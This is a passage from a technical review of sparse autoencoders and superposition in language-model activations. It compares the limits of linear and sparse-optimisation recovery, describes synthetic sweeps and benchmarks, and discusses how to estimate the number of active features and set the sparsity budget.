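Beyond that point, the share of inputs with an error rises quickly, but each input has few errors at first. Under the same normal approximation, about one input in ten has at least one reading that is wrong by more than 0.5 when 25 features are active. With 30 active, about half of inputs do. With 40 active, an average of about ten of the 65,536 readings per input are wrong by that much.

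The figure of about 200 for sparse optimisation is an empirical threshold rather than a guarantee. The classical theorem gives the required number of dimensions only to order k log(m/k). The factor of 2 is a rule of thumb for where recovery tends to break down with random directions and no noise. The rule requires 2,298 dimensions at k = 198, but it is too approximate for that precision to mean much.

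The ratio between 200 and 17 therefore exaggerates the advantage of the better decoder. A factor of 4 in the elevenfold difference comes from 1/ε², and a factor of 2.8 comes from the larger logarithm in the linear guarantee, which has to cover all 65,536 readings with 99% probability. Most of the gap is probably still real, because a linear readout already makes errors on about half of all inputs at k = 30.

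Weak features sharply lower the linear limits. To separate a feature of strength 0.5 from inactive ones, the error ε on each reading must stay below 0.25. Halving ε cuts the guaranteed number of active features to about a quarter, from 17 to 4.

### The comparison of 920 with 20,000 dimensions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts, with 100 active at once. They write that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language-model width of 4,096 lies between the two, which suggests that sparse optimisation could recover the concepts from such a layer but a linear probe could not.

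The theorems state only how the required width grows, so each expression must be multiplied by an unknown constant. Both numbers come from setting that constant to one. The expression k ln(m/k) is 100 × 9.21, or about 920, and (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) is about 20,000. The rule of thumb's factor of 2 would raise the first number to about 1,840, and switching to base-2 logarithms alone would raise it to about 1,330.

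The lower bound behind the figure of 20,000 requires ε to exceed √5·k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 in this example. An error that large exceeds any feature's strength, so the theorem isn't useful here. The version for on/off features has a looser stated condition, k < √m, which the example meets, but its constant is also unspecified.

The figure also refers to success on every input. For a fixed set of 100 active features, the explicit formula with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 guarantees accurate linear readouts at about 15,300 dimensions, fewer than the supposed requirement. The explicit construction that works for every input needs about 2.6 million. The comparison does show that requiring one linear readout to work for every input takes relatively more dimensions as the number of active features, k, rises, because the ratio between its two expressions is k/ln k, or about 22 at k = 100.

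### How sparse features must be for an SAE to recover them

The limits so far concern decoders designed with knowledge of the feature directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* studies what an SAE learns when it is trained only to reconstruct activations. The SAE has no biases, and its encoder and decoder share weights. Each feature is independently zero with probability *S*, and the paper proves feature recovery in the limit as *S* approaches 1.

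In that limit, an SAE that uses the true feature directions reaches the lowest possible loss and recovers the features exactly, provided it has at least as many latents as features and no two directions have a positive overlap. If it has exactly as many latents as features, the paper also argues that this solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents. The proof works because nearly every non-empty input then has exactly one active feature, and the ReLU removes the negative readings that this feature causes in the other latents.

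When a layer has many features, inputs rarely have just one active unless *S* is extremely close to 1. In the earlier case of 65,536 features with 20 active on average, *S* is 0.9997, but almost no input has exactly one active feature. For 99% of inputs with any active features to have exactly one, each feature would have to be active on only about 3 inputs in 10 million.

The condition on overlaps also limits the number of features, because at most 2*d* directions in *d* dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another. At width 2,304 that allows 4,608 features, far fewer than 65,536. The paper notes that TopK and JumpReLU encoders may tolerate some positive overlaps.

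For less sparse features, the paper argues that SAEs generally fail to recover the true strengths, because the solution it derives causes the shrinkage described earlier. This negative result is less secure than the positive one, because the proof solves for a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, and in a problem of this kind such a point need not be the minimum. Neither result gives a number of active features at which recovery breaks down. In the paper's simulation, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer different features as the features became sparser, which fits the theory but doesn't locate a threshold.

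### Noise, correlated directions and an unknown dictionary

Real activations contain more than a sum of sparse features, and the remainder acts as noise. *High-probability guarantees* divides the permitted error between this noise and interference. Allotting half to noise reduces the guaranteed number of active features from 17 to 4. This division is conservative because the two sources of error are independent, so they rarely reach their extremes together and their variances add. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each reading has a variance of 0.0025, which at this width is about the variance that six extra active features would add.

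Noise also changes sparse optimisation, because the decoder can no longer insist that Wf equal *h* exactly. The usual replacement minimises

½‖h − Wf‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₘ|),

where λ sets how much reconstruction error the decoder accepts for a sparser list. If restricted isometry holds at order 2k with a constant *c* below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, a closely related method keeps the error in the recovered strengths in proportion to the noise. Features weaker than that error can still disappear.

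Correlated directions can easily break this guarantee. If two unit directions overlap by some amount, the squared length of their difference shrinks by the same proportion, so *c* can't be smaller than the largest overlap. A single pair with an overlap of 0.42 invalidates the guarantee for the whole layer. Recovery may still work on inputs that don't involve that pair, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

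The guarantee for linear readouts can also fail, because it assumes that the directions are independent of which features are active together. The overlaps of related features can add up instead of cancelling, so even small overlaps can cause a large error. Random directions typically overlap by 0.02. If 17 active features, the number the theorem allows, each overlap by 0.03 with an absent feature, they produce a false reading of 0.51, which exceeds the permitted error.

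A separate readout vector can remove some of this interference. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. The readout vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so it reads the first feature perfectly whether or not the second is active. Garg and colleagues apply this idea to whole layers, constructing directions that are almost parallel but still allow accurate readouts at a width of order k² log m. This works when each readout vector is nearly at right angles to the other features' storage directions. A difference between an SAE's encoder and decoder weights for the same feature therefore isn't necessarily an error. The correction also amplifies noise, by 25% in the example above, because (1, −0.75) has length 1.25.

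An unknown dictionary is a more basic problem, because every limit for sparse optimisation assumes that the decoder has the true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish recovering the strengths with a known dictionary from identifying the dictionary, and restricted isometry helps only with recovering the strengths. Other theorems show that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the dictionary, but they don't guarantee that a training procedure will find it. Shi and colleagues add that each of these theorems depends on its own assumptions about the data. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, poorly learned directions were the main obstacle to recovery.

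It is also hard to check whether a trained dictionary meets the theory's conditions. The number of active features it can represent uniquely depends on the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, which is usually computationally infeasible to find.

Errors in the learned directions also limit reconstruction. Suppose each one has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction, and the errors are unrelated. Even with exactly the right latents active, the reconstruction misses about 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the activation's squared norm. That share is roughly the same with 5 active features as with 50, so a dictionary can have a large normalised error even on tokens whose active count is far below every limit in the table.

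## Measuring recovery on synthetic data as more features are switched on

In synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features, so they can mark each latent that a dictionary activates as right or wrong. Because the true features of real activations are unknown, nobody can tell directly whether a large error there comes from too many active features or from badly learned directions.

### The sweep

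The basic experiment keeps the layer fixed and raises the number of active features.

1. Fix the width *d* and the feature count *m*, and draw *m* random directions of length one. Keep them for the whole sweep.
2. Choose *k*. For each sample, pick *k* features at random, give each a strength, and add up the scaled directions to get the activation.
3. Train a dictionary on such samples and test it on new ones with the same *k*.
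4. Match latents to true features, one to one, by how closely their directions agree.
5. Record support recovery, direction recovery and normalised error separately. Then raise *k* and repeat, well past the point where theory predicts failure.

Precision and recall on each sample measure support recovery, and the cosine similarity between each latent's dictionary column and its matched feature measures direction recovery. Reporting the spread as well as the average helps, since an average of 0.5 could mean that half the directions are perfect and the other half useless. Active features also need a minimum strength, because a feature at strength 0.001 counts towards *k* even though almost any noise will hide it.

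Many studies instead report a single score, the mean correlation. They pair each latent with one feature, compute the correlation between their strengths across samples, and average over the pairs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to scale. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that two failures can give the same low score. The dictionary may have the right directions while the encoder activates the wrong latents, or the directions may be wrong.

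### Three encoders at 128 dimensions

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* contains the sweep closest to this design. It represents *m* = 1,024 features in *d* = 128 dimensions and varies the number of active features, *k*, from 1 to 49. Under the rule of thumb d ≥ 2k ln(m/k), the limit for sparse optimisation is 15 active features, while the guarantee for a linear readout covers only one. At k = 49, the rule would require about 298 dimensions, more than twice the number available.

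The study compared three encoders. The first is an ordinary TopK encoder, which computes all the latents in one step. The second, IHT-SAE, is named after iterative hard thresholding, a classical method. It starts from the TopK result, reconstructs the activation, and computes the residual (the part the reconstruction misses). It then adjusts every latent according to how well its direction matches the residual, keeps at most *k* latents, and repeats the process up to 32 times. The third is matching pursuit, which adds latents one at a time.

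The iterative encoder recovered features that the one-step encoder could not. Matching pursuit ideally takes exactly *k* steps, each adding one new, correct latent, so its user must know how many features are active. The iterative encoder can take any number of steps, although it still needs a budget.

Because each encoder learned its own dictionary, these F1 scores don't show whether the improvement came from better inference, better dictionary directions or both.

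### Training at one active count and testing at another

The same study also varied the number of active features in training and testing. For each *k*, training samples had from 1 to *k* active features, while every test sample had exactly *k*. At *k* = 40, training samples averaged 20.5 active features, and only one in 40 had all 40. A low score at *k* = 40 therefore partly reflects how rare such inputs were in training.

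Retraining at every *k* measures what a layer of a given width can support, whereas training once and raising *k* only in the test measures how well an existing dictionary handles inputs with more active features than it was trained on. In the earlier worked example, a cut-off of 0.5 suits 20 active features but lets through hundreds of false positives with 100. Retraining on inputs with 100 active features could raise the cut-off and remove nearly all of these false positives, though some active features would then be missed. Someone who only raised *k* in the test would mistakenly attribute all the false positives to the layer's width.

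The second kind is more realistic for language models, because a dictionary trained on ordinary text is then applied to any token. However, this kind can't show that the activation has lost the information.

Unfamiliar combinations of features can cause the same problem even if *k* stays the same. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on three features in two dimensions, with two active at a time, and left one of the three pairs out of the training data. With a hidden layer added to the encoder, the SAE recovered the two training pairs almost perfectly but still misidentified every sample of the missing pair as one of those two.

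### Why a one-step encoder cannot be exact

An SAE's encoder is fast because it learns a single mapping from inputs to features during training, then applies it to every input. Statisticians call this amortisation, and the accuracy lost compared with solving each input separately is the amortisation gap. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that the gap can't be zero for a one-step encoder that has to handle every input with up to *k* active features, where *k* is at least 2. This is true even when sparse optimisation would recover all of those features exactly.

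The proof uses the encoder's values before the ReLU. For *m* inputs, each with a single feature active at strength 1, these values form a table with one row per input and one column per latent.

1. The readings are a linear function of activations in *d* dimensions, so the table has rank at most *d*.
2. On each of these inputs, the latent for the active feature must read 1. The others must read zero or less, so that the ReLU removes them.
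3. Now activate features *i* and *j* together. Linear readings add, so latent *i* reads 1 plus whatever feature *j* contributes to it. The total must still be 1, so that contribution must be exactly zero.
4. The same holds for every pair. The table therefore has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives it rank *m*. But *m* is larger than *d*, which is a contradiction.

Step 3 accounts for the earlier example with three directions at 120°, where two active features each read ½ instead of 1.

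The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible input. It doesn't quantify the error or rule out an encoder that is nearly right on nearly all inputs. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that earlier positive results for one-step encoders assumed random inputs and an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary. The theorem therefore establishes that a gap exists, but experiments are needed to show whether it matters.

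### Swapping the encoder and the dictionary

An SAE can fail because of its encoder, its dictionary or both. On synthetic data, an experimenter can replace each part separately.

| | Trained encoder | Per-input inference |
|---|---|---|
| **True dictionary** | Shows how well an encoder can be trained when the directions are right | Shows whether recovery is possible at this *k* |
| **Learned dictionary** | The ordinary SAE | Shows what better inference could get out of the learned directions |

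The first test is per-input inference with the true dictionary, often called the oracle. If it fails, *k* is too large for that method at that width, and retraining the SAE is unlikely to help. If it succeeds while the SAE fails, overload is not the explanation, and two other combinations help locate the fault: per-input inference with the learned dictionary, and the SAE's encoder with the true dictionary. A swap that brings no improvement is harder to interpret. If per-input inference doesn't improve recovery with the learned dictionary, the encoder may still be faulty, because better inference can't do much with bad directions.

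O'Neill and colleagues tested all four combinations on a small problem with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Given the true dictionary, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher in mean correlation than the SAE's one-step encoder, and per-input optimisation did best, peaking at about 0.75. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, per-input optimisation on the SAE's dictionary scored about the same as the SAE's own encoder, so better inference made little difference once the SAE had learned the directions. Sparse coding, which fits the feature strengths for each training input along with the dictionary, scored more than 10% higher than the other methods.

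By the rule of thumb, this small problem needs about 10 dimensions and has only 8, so perfect recovery was probably impossible for every method. O'Neill and colleagues also ran a larger, more informative test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions, when about 156 are needed. They trained the encoders directly on the true strengths, and the advantage of a hidden layer was slightly larger than in the small problem. They also varied *m* and *d* with three and nine active features. Sparse coding beat the SAE in almost every case, by the widest margin where recovery is theoretically possible.

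### Where the oracle succeeds and SAEs do not

Barin-Pacela and colleagues made the same comparison with up to 10,000 features. They used FISTA for per-input inference, a standard algorithm for the penalised problem described earlier, in which λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. FISTA starts with all strengths at zero. At each step it computes the residual, adjusts every strength to reduce it, then shrinks all the strengths slightly and sets the smallest to zero. Unlike matching pursuit, it can therefore remove a feature that it included by mistake.

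The first experiment varied the width *d*, for 50 to 200 features with 3, 5 or 10 active. With the true dictionary, FISTA's mean correlation rose sharply to nearly 1 once *d* passed roughly 2k ln(m/k), which is about 60 dimensions for 200 features with 10 active. This result supports the factor of 2 in the rule. The SAEs also improved with width but levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5. Overload can't explain these lower scores at widths where FISTA recovers the features almost perfectly.

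Next they replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA and kept its learned dictionary. For most SAEs this changed little, and both the original encoder and FISTA scored between about 0.15 and 0.4. A classical method called DL-FISTA, which alternates between inferring strengths with FISTA and updating the dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. The choice of λ does not explain the low scores, because even at the best value, with 5,000 features, FISTA on the learned dictionaries of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs improved only from about 0.25 to 0.4.

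The learned columns had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's directions reached a cosine similarity above 0.9, while most SAEs stayed well below that. With 5,000 features, both methods ended at about 0.2 to 0.35. At 10,000, DL-FISTA's mean correlation dropped to about 0.3, while the oracle's stayed above 0.95. No method in the study could learn thousands of directions well, so the failure shouldn't be attributed entirely to SAEs.

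The encoders also activated mostly wrong latents. With 10 of 5,000 features active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents and the JumpReLU SAE about 300, but only about one latent was correct for each SAE. The TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3% of them were correct. With 100 features in total, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated around 90% of their latents, for a precision of about 0.1, the same as if they had activated every latent.

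TopK with 100 features is an exception to the general finding, because its main problem appears to be the encoder. Its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on that dictionary scored about 0.87. But in a separate experiment with the same number of features and the same *k*, complete TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45. The paper is inconsistent about larger sizes. According to the text, TopK's advantage in directions vanishes, but according to a figure caption, the cosine similarity stays above 0.9 throughout. If the caption is right, the encoder would be TopK's main problem at every size.

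Extra training data helped only the classical method, DL-FISTA, by much. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active, almost exactly the rule's limit, its score rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. The TopK and ReLU SAEs barely improved with up to 100,000 samples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also varied *k* directly, with 1,000 features. They increased *d* along with *k* to stay at the rule's limit, so the results show the effect of a higher *k* when the width keeps pace, rather than at fixed width. On unfamiliar combinations of features, the oracle stayed close to perfect. DL-FISTA beat a linear probe up to k = 10 and then collapsed, because it could no longer learn the dictionary. More active features can therefore make each activation harder to decode and also make the directions harder to learn from the data as a whole. Adding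 enough width to fix the decoding may still leave the directions hard to learn.

### Two benchmarks on opposite sides of the limit

The same rule helps to interpret benchmarks that were not designed as sweeps. SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) has 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average. By the rule, it needs about 420 dimensions. It has 768, which is enough for about 70 active features.

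Overload is therefore a poor explanation for why the SAEs did worse than the supervised probes. The probes, which covered the 4,096 most frequent features, also did far better than the guarantee for linear readouts, which holds only up to about 6 active features at this width. That guarantee requires every reading on an input to be accurate, whereas F1 can stay high despite occasional errors. Training on labels can probably also adjust a probe's readout vector to avoid the features that interfere most often.

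Other properties of the benchmark are more likely causes. The SAEs have 4,096 latents for four times as many features, which makes them more likely to merge several features into one latent. Many features also form hierarchies, in which a specific feature, such as a dog breed, can be active only if its parent is. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs explained more variance but detected features slightly less well. Making activation strengths more variable improved direction recovery and reduced F1 for every type of SAE. Strong activations made the directions easier to learn, but weak ones were hard to distinguish from interference.

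The benchmark's sweep over widths, described earlier, crosses the rule's limit. At 256 dimensions the limit is about 18 active features, roughly half the average number active in the benchmark. Matching pursuit's explained variance rose as the width shrank, so its reconstruction error would not have shown that the limit had been crossed.

The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues has 100 dimensions, but the rule requires about 200 because 20 of the 3,200 features are active on average. A hundred dimensions are enough for only 8 active features, and about one sample in 500 has 8 or fewer. Most of the SAEs found almost none of the directions, even when all features were equally common, and this looks like a clear result of having too many features active at once.

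The TopK SAE found nearly all the directions in the same data, which contradicts that explanation. The rule applies to decoding a single activation when the directions are already known. An SAE learns a direction from every sample in which the feature appears, and interference that ruins one sample can average out over thousands. The rule therefore doesn't limit dictionary learning, and the number of active features alone can't explain why the other three SAEs failed.

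The exception doesn't refute the rule either, because Korznikov and colleagues measured directions, not the support (the set of active features) on each sample. A rough calculation suggests that support recovery was poor even for TopK. If all strengths are 1, the dictionary is perfect, and the encoder keeps the 20 highest linear readings, typical interference is 0.45. With nearly 3,200 inactive candidates, about 13 of the 20 selected latents would then be false. But when a latent fires, its own feature would be present about a third of the time, compared with one time in 160 by chance. That may be enough to keep the learned direction aligned with the feature.

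When some features were much rarer than others, TopK missed more than half of the directions. *d*, *m* and average *k* were unchanged, so the rule can't explain the difference. The rarest features appeared in about one sample in 300,000, which gives an SAE few examples to learn from. Running per-input inference on the same samples with the true directions, and scoring how well it identifies the active features, would show how much of the remaining failure is due to overload.

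### What goes wrong when only the error is recorded

Outside the limit, even random directions can give a low reconstruction error. In 100 dimensions, the best match among 3,200 random directions typically accounts for about 12% of an activation's squared length. If matching pursuit removed the same share of the remainder at every step, 20 steps would leave about 8%. Later steps remove somewhat less, but a dictionary of random directions could still explain a large majority of the variance. Explaining 70% of the variance in this setting is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

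Error can rise with *k*, the number of active features, for reasons other than overload. An encoder that can report only a fixed number of features leaves out more of them as *k* grows, even if a decoder could identify them all. Error also rises if the encoder saw few inputs with many active features in training. Inaccurate feature directions add further error, which may be large even when few features are active.

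Comparing the SAE with the oracle separates these cases. If the oracle's support recovery stays high as the SAE's error rises, the activation still determines which features are active, and the SAE is at fault. If the oracle's support recovery drops at the same *k* where the SAE's error rises, overload is a good explanation. The comparison requires support scores because, once *k* is past the limit, the oracle can also reconstruct an activation from the wrong features.

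### The same methods on language models

Researchers have also tried several of these encoders on real activations, where they can't check the recovered features against known ones. O'Neill and colleagues trained three types of dictionary on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The ordinary SAE had a normalised error of 0.061 with about 36 active latents. An encoder with a hidden layer did slightly better on both measures, with an error of 0.055 and about 31 active latents. Sparse coding, which the team had not tuned for this scale, had an error of 0.070 with about 19.

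They also had one copy of a language model write an explanation of each latent and another use it to predict which examples would activate the latent. The median score was about 0.6 for the SAE and for sparse coding, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. This suggests that a more powerful encoder can still produce interpretable latents. However, a latent can be easy to explain without matching a feature that the model uses.

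Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers on the latents for eight text datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's profession or the sentiment of a review.

| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by between 0.3 and 2.2 percentage points, and beat the probe on six. On Pythia-70M, its lead of 0.17 points is about as large as the variation between runs of the probe. The order of the methods fits the synthetic results, but the test is a weak check on recovery. A classifier can combine many latents, none of which needs to match a feature, and the test texts were not chosen to include unfamiliar combinations. The result does show that per-input inference is practical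 with a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

*High-probability guarantees* compared its encoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, using simple children's stories and a budget of 32 latents. Replacing the model's activations with the TopK SAE's reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit cut that increase to 0.041. The iterative encoder gave no clear improvement, as the loss rose by 0.098 with four steps and 0.132 with sixteen. All of them explained about 99.9% of the variance, so comparing variance explained would not have revealed the difference.

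The iterative encoder did help on CLIP, an image model, where it reduced the added loss from 0.056 to between 0.023 and 0.029, close to matching pursuit's 0.020. The paper attributes the contrast to the strengths of the latents. In Qwen3-4B, a few are far larger than the rest, and matching pursuit can subtract those before they distort the readings of weaker ones. If that is correct, matching pursuit's advantage on the language model comes from handling very strong features, and we can infer little from it about how many were active. Its lower loss on Qwen3-4B also doesn't establish that it found more of the model's features, given its poor detection scores on SynthSAEBench.

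## Estimating the active count and setting the sparsity budget

Checking whether a token in a language model exceeds the limits calculated earlier requires knowing its *k*. Per-token L0 is a poor substitute because it depends on how the dictionary was trained. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2b with average L0 values that included 10, 200, 750 and 2,000. The layer's activations were the same each time, so at most one of these values can equal the average active count.

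Two dictionaries can give different counts even if both reproduce the activations perfectly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an example with features for "pet", "cat" and "dog". A text about a cat activates "pet" and "cat", and one about a dog activates "pet" and "dog". A dictionary with three directions, one per feature, uses two latents for each text. A dictionary with two directions, one for "pet plus cat" and one for "pet plus dog", uses one latent for each text and produces the same activations, so the activations alone don't show whether *k* is 1 or 2.

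### An early attempt to measure sparsity

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a measure that would return roughly *k* on data with a known active count. They learned a dictionary by sparse coding and inferred the strengths for each activation separately. On synthetic data, the number of non-zero strengths was too high. A better measure was what they call the normalised loss:

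(‖h − Wf‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|) / (λ · max|fᵢ|),

with the top and bottom each averaged over activations. If the reconstruction is perfect and all active features are equally strong, the first term vanishes and the rest equals *k*.

The measure was accurate up to about 20 active features and then levelled off, so a value near where it levels off could come from a much higher count. Deng and colleagues applied it to the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of BERT, TinyStories, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 models, and found values within the accurate range and far below the value for random normal data. In four BERT models reading Wikipedia abstracts, activations were sparsest in the first and last layers.

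These results support the idea that activations are sparse sums, but the measure counts weak features only in proportion to their strength. If 200 features are active with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/200, a perfect reconstruction would score about 5.9, the sum of those strengths. Deng and colleagues also warn that the measure may become less accurate when features greatly outnumber dimensions, as they do in heavy superposition, because sparse sums then start to look like random normal data.

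### When the active count is unique

Peng and colleagues describe conditions under which the ambiguity about *k* disappears. In their theory, activations are built from "atomic" features, and *k* is the largest number active on any input. The theory has three conditions:

1. Every activation is exactly a sum of at most *k* atomic features with non-negative strengths.
2. No list with 2*k* or fewer non-zero strengths shrinks below a fixed fraction of its length when the layer compresses it. This is the lower half of restricted isometry at order 2*k*.
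3. The inputs are rich. Every set of *k* features occurs together, in such varied proportions that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting lists of strengths.

Peng and colleagues prove that if another dictionary also reproduces every activation exactly and meets the second condition for its own maximum count, that maximum is at least *k*. If the other dictionary has the same maximum and the same number of directions as the atomic dictionary, the two are identical apart from the order of the directions. If it has fewer directions, it must use at least 2*k* of them on some input. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries, even ones whose maximum is *k*.

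The proof of the doubling starts from a smaller rival that never uses 2*k* directions and derives a contradiction.

1. Take any *k* atomic features. The rival has finitely many sets of directions that it could use for their combinations. Because the inputs are rich, one of these sets must cover every combination.
2. Link each atomic feature to the rival directions needed to reproduce it. Any group of up to *k* atomic features then has links to fewer than 2*k* rival directions in total, because a single set covers the whole group.
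3. Any group of up to 2*k* atomic features is linearly independent, so it has links to at least as many rival directions as it has members.
4. Peng and colleagues prove a new version of Hall's marriage theorem, a result about pairing off two sets. It implies that every atomic feature can be paired with a different rival direction. The rival therefore has at least as many directions as the atomic dictionary, which contradicts the assumption that it is smaller.

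The theorem doesn't apply to the pet example because the example's inputs aren't rich. "Cat" always appears with "pet" and never with "dog". If "cat" did appear alone, the smaller dictionary could no longer represent it with one latent.

Real inputs can't strictly meet the richness condition either. A model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible inputs, and each activation lies on a single line, so the activations always fit within finitely many one-dimensional subspaces. The second condition also assumes that some decoder could identify the active features on every input, which excludes the most severe kind of overload, though an SAE's encoder could still fail on some inputs. So the theory gives *k* a clear meaning but no way to find out whether a token has too many active features for any decoder to identify.

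### Testing the theory of atomic features

No trained SAE reproduces activations exactly, so nobody can test the doubling result by finding a smaller exact dictionary. Peng and colleagues prove an approximate result for SAEs with fewer latents than there are atomic features. If the budget matches the true count and no two features always occur together, the SAE recovers the most common features. A feature is common enough to be recovered if its frequency exceeds some multiple of the combined frequency of all features that rank too low to get a latent.

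They derived three predictions from this result and a related one for hierarchies, and tested them on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

- Features of small SAEs should reappear in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE.
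- SAEs trained on different data should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions of greatest variance.
- Large SAEs should recover both general features and their special cases. On three hierarchies of known categories, average recovery was best in the two largest sizes.

The third test also showed that a small budget can make an SAE lose a general feature. An SAE with 512 latents had one that detected words beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent detected only 24% of the "ab" words, because another latent had merged "a" with "ab". With 131,072 latents, it detected 95%. The smaller SAEs had a budget of 32 latents per text and the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave SAEs of every size the larger budget, the general "a" feature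 was no longer lost at intermediate sizes.

This is good evidence that SAEs find some stable structure, but it doesn't show that the structure is atomic. Common patterns in text could produce stable directions even if no exact sparse dictionary exists. A more demanding test would use activations inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a next step. It would also need a version of the doubling result that tolerates reconstruction error. Then a smaller dictionary with nearly the same error and less than twice the maximum count would refute the theory.

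### What a budget below the true count does

Researchers often compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this method can lead researchers to reject a perfect dictionary.

The first toy model has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions, so they don't interfere. Each is active on 40% of inputs, which gives an average of two active features, and the first tends to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with a budget of 2 learned all five directions. A second SAE started at the correct solution and was trained with a budget of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the first feature tended to be absent while the others were active, those latents gained a negative component of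 it instead, and when the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them.

A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, again at right angles, with 11 active on average. With a budget of 11, the SAE learned every feature. With 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than one with the correct dictionary and the same budget (4.88).

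Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain the result with two features at right angles and a budget of one latent. The first feature is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. Each feature has strength 1 when active.

- With the correct directions, the SAE makes no error when the first feature is alone and misses the second when both are active. The mean squared error is 0.4.
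- If the first latent instead points between the features, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, the error is 0.308 when the first feature is alone and 0.077 when both are active. The mean drops to 0.154.

An even better solution for this data has one latent for the first feature and another for the pair. It has no error, although no latent represents the second feature on its own.

They also prove a more general result for TopK SAEs whose features are at right angles to each other. Suppose the budget of *K* latents includes one feature but leaves out another that is active. Tilting the first feature's latent slightly towards the missing feature reduces the error on that input in proportion to the tilt. The added error on other inputs grows only with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt always lowers the loss. This situation can arise whenever an input has more than *K* active features,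 even if the average is exactly *K*.

The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. It predicts a positive component of the missing feature even when the two features are uncorrelated. The trained SAEs showed no mixing in that case, and a negative component when the correlation was negative. This may be because the proof leaves out biases. A trained SAE's biases can supply the average contribution of the missing features, so the latents can only make use of their correlations.

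A budget that is too low early in training can also cause lasting errors. In the model with 11 active features, an SAE whose budget started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 still learned the correct features, but one whose budget started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

### The budget at which latents overlap least

If several latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this overlap to look for the right budget. They train SAEs with a range of budgets and calculate the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary columns in each SAE. In the toy model with 50 features, this average was lowest at a budget of 11, the true active count. JumpReLU SAEs gave broadly the same result, and their L0 settled near 11 for a wide range of penalties without being set to it.

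These features were at right angles, so the researchers repeated the test with 50 features in 40 dimensions. The overlap was still roughly lowest at the true count. This setup has only mild superposition, since the earlier rule of thumb requires about 33 dimensions for 11 active features out of 50. The test doesn't show whether the estimator works when features far outnumber dimensions or when inputs are overloaded.

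The estimator doesn't always return the average *k*. In another test, an SAE with only 25 latents for the 50 features had its lowest overlap at about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. The estimator therefore gives a suitable budget for a particular dictionary, but it underestimates *k* if the dictionary lacks latents for many features.

The estimator could also be misleading if the model's own features overlap systematically. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word lists, related words had overlapping directions, so the directions in a correct dictionary for such a network would have to overlap too.

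In language models, the clearest signal was usually an "elbow", the point below which the overlap rises sharply. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on layers of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the elbow was at an L0 of around 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a separate benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that limits each classifier to a few latents. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked had an L0 below 100.

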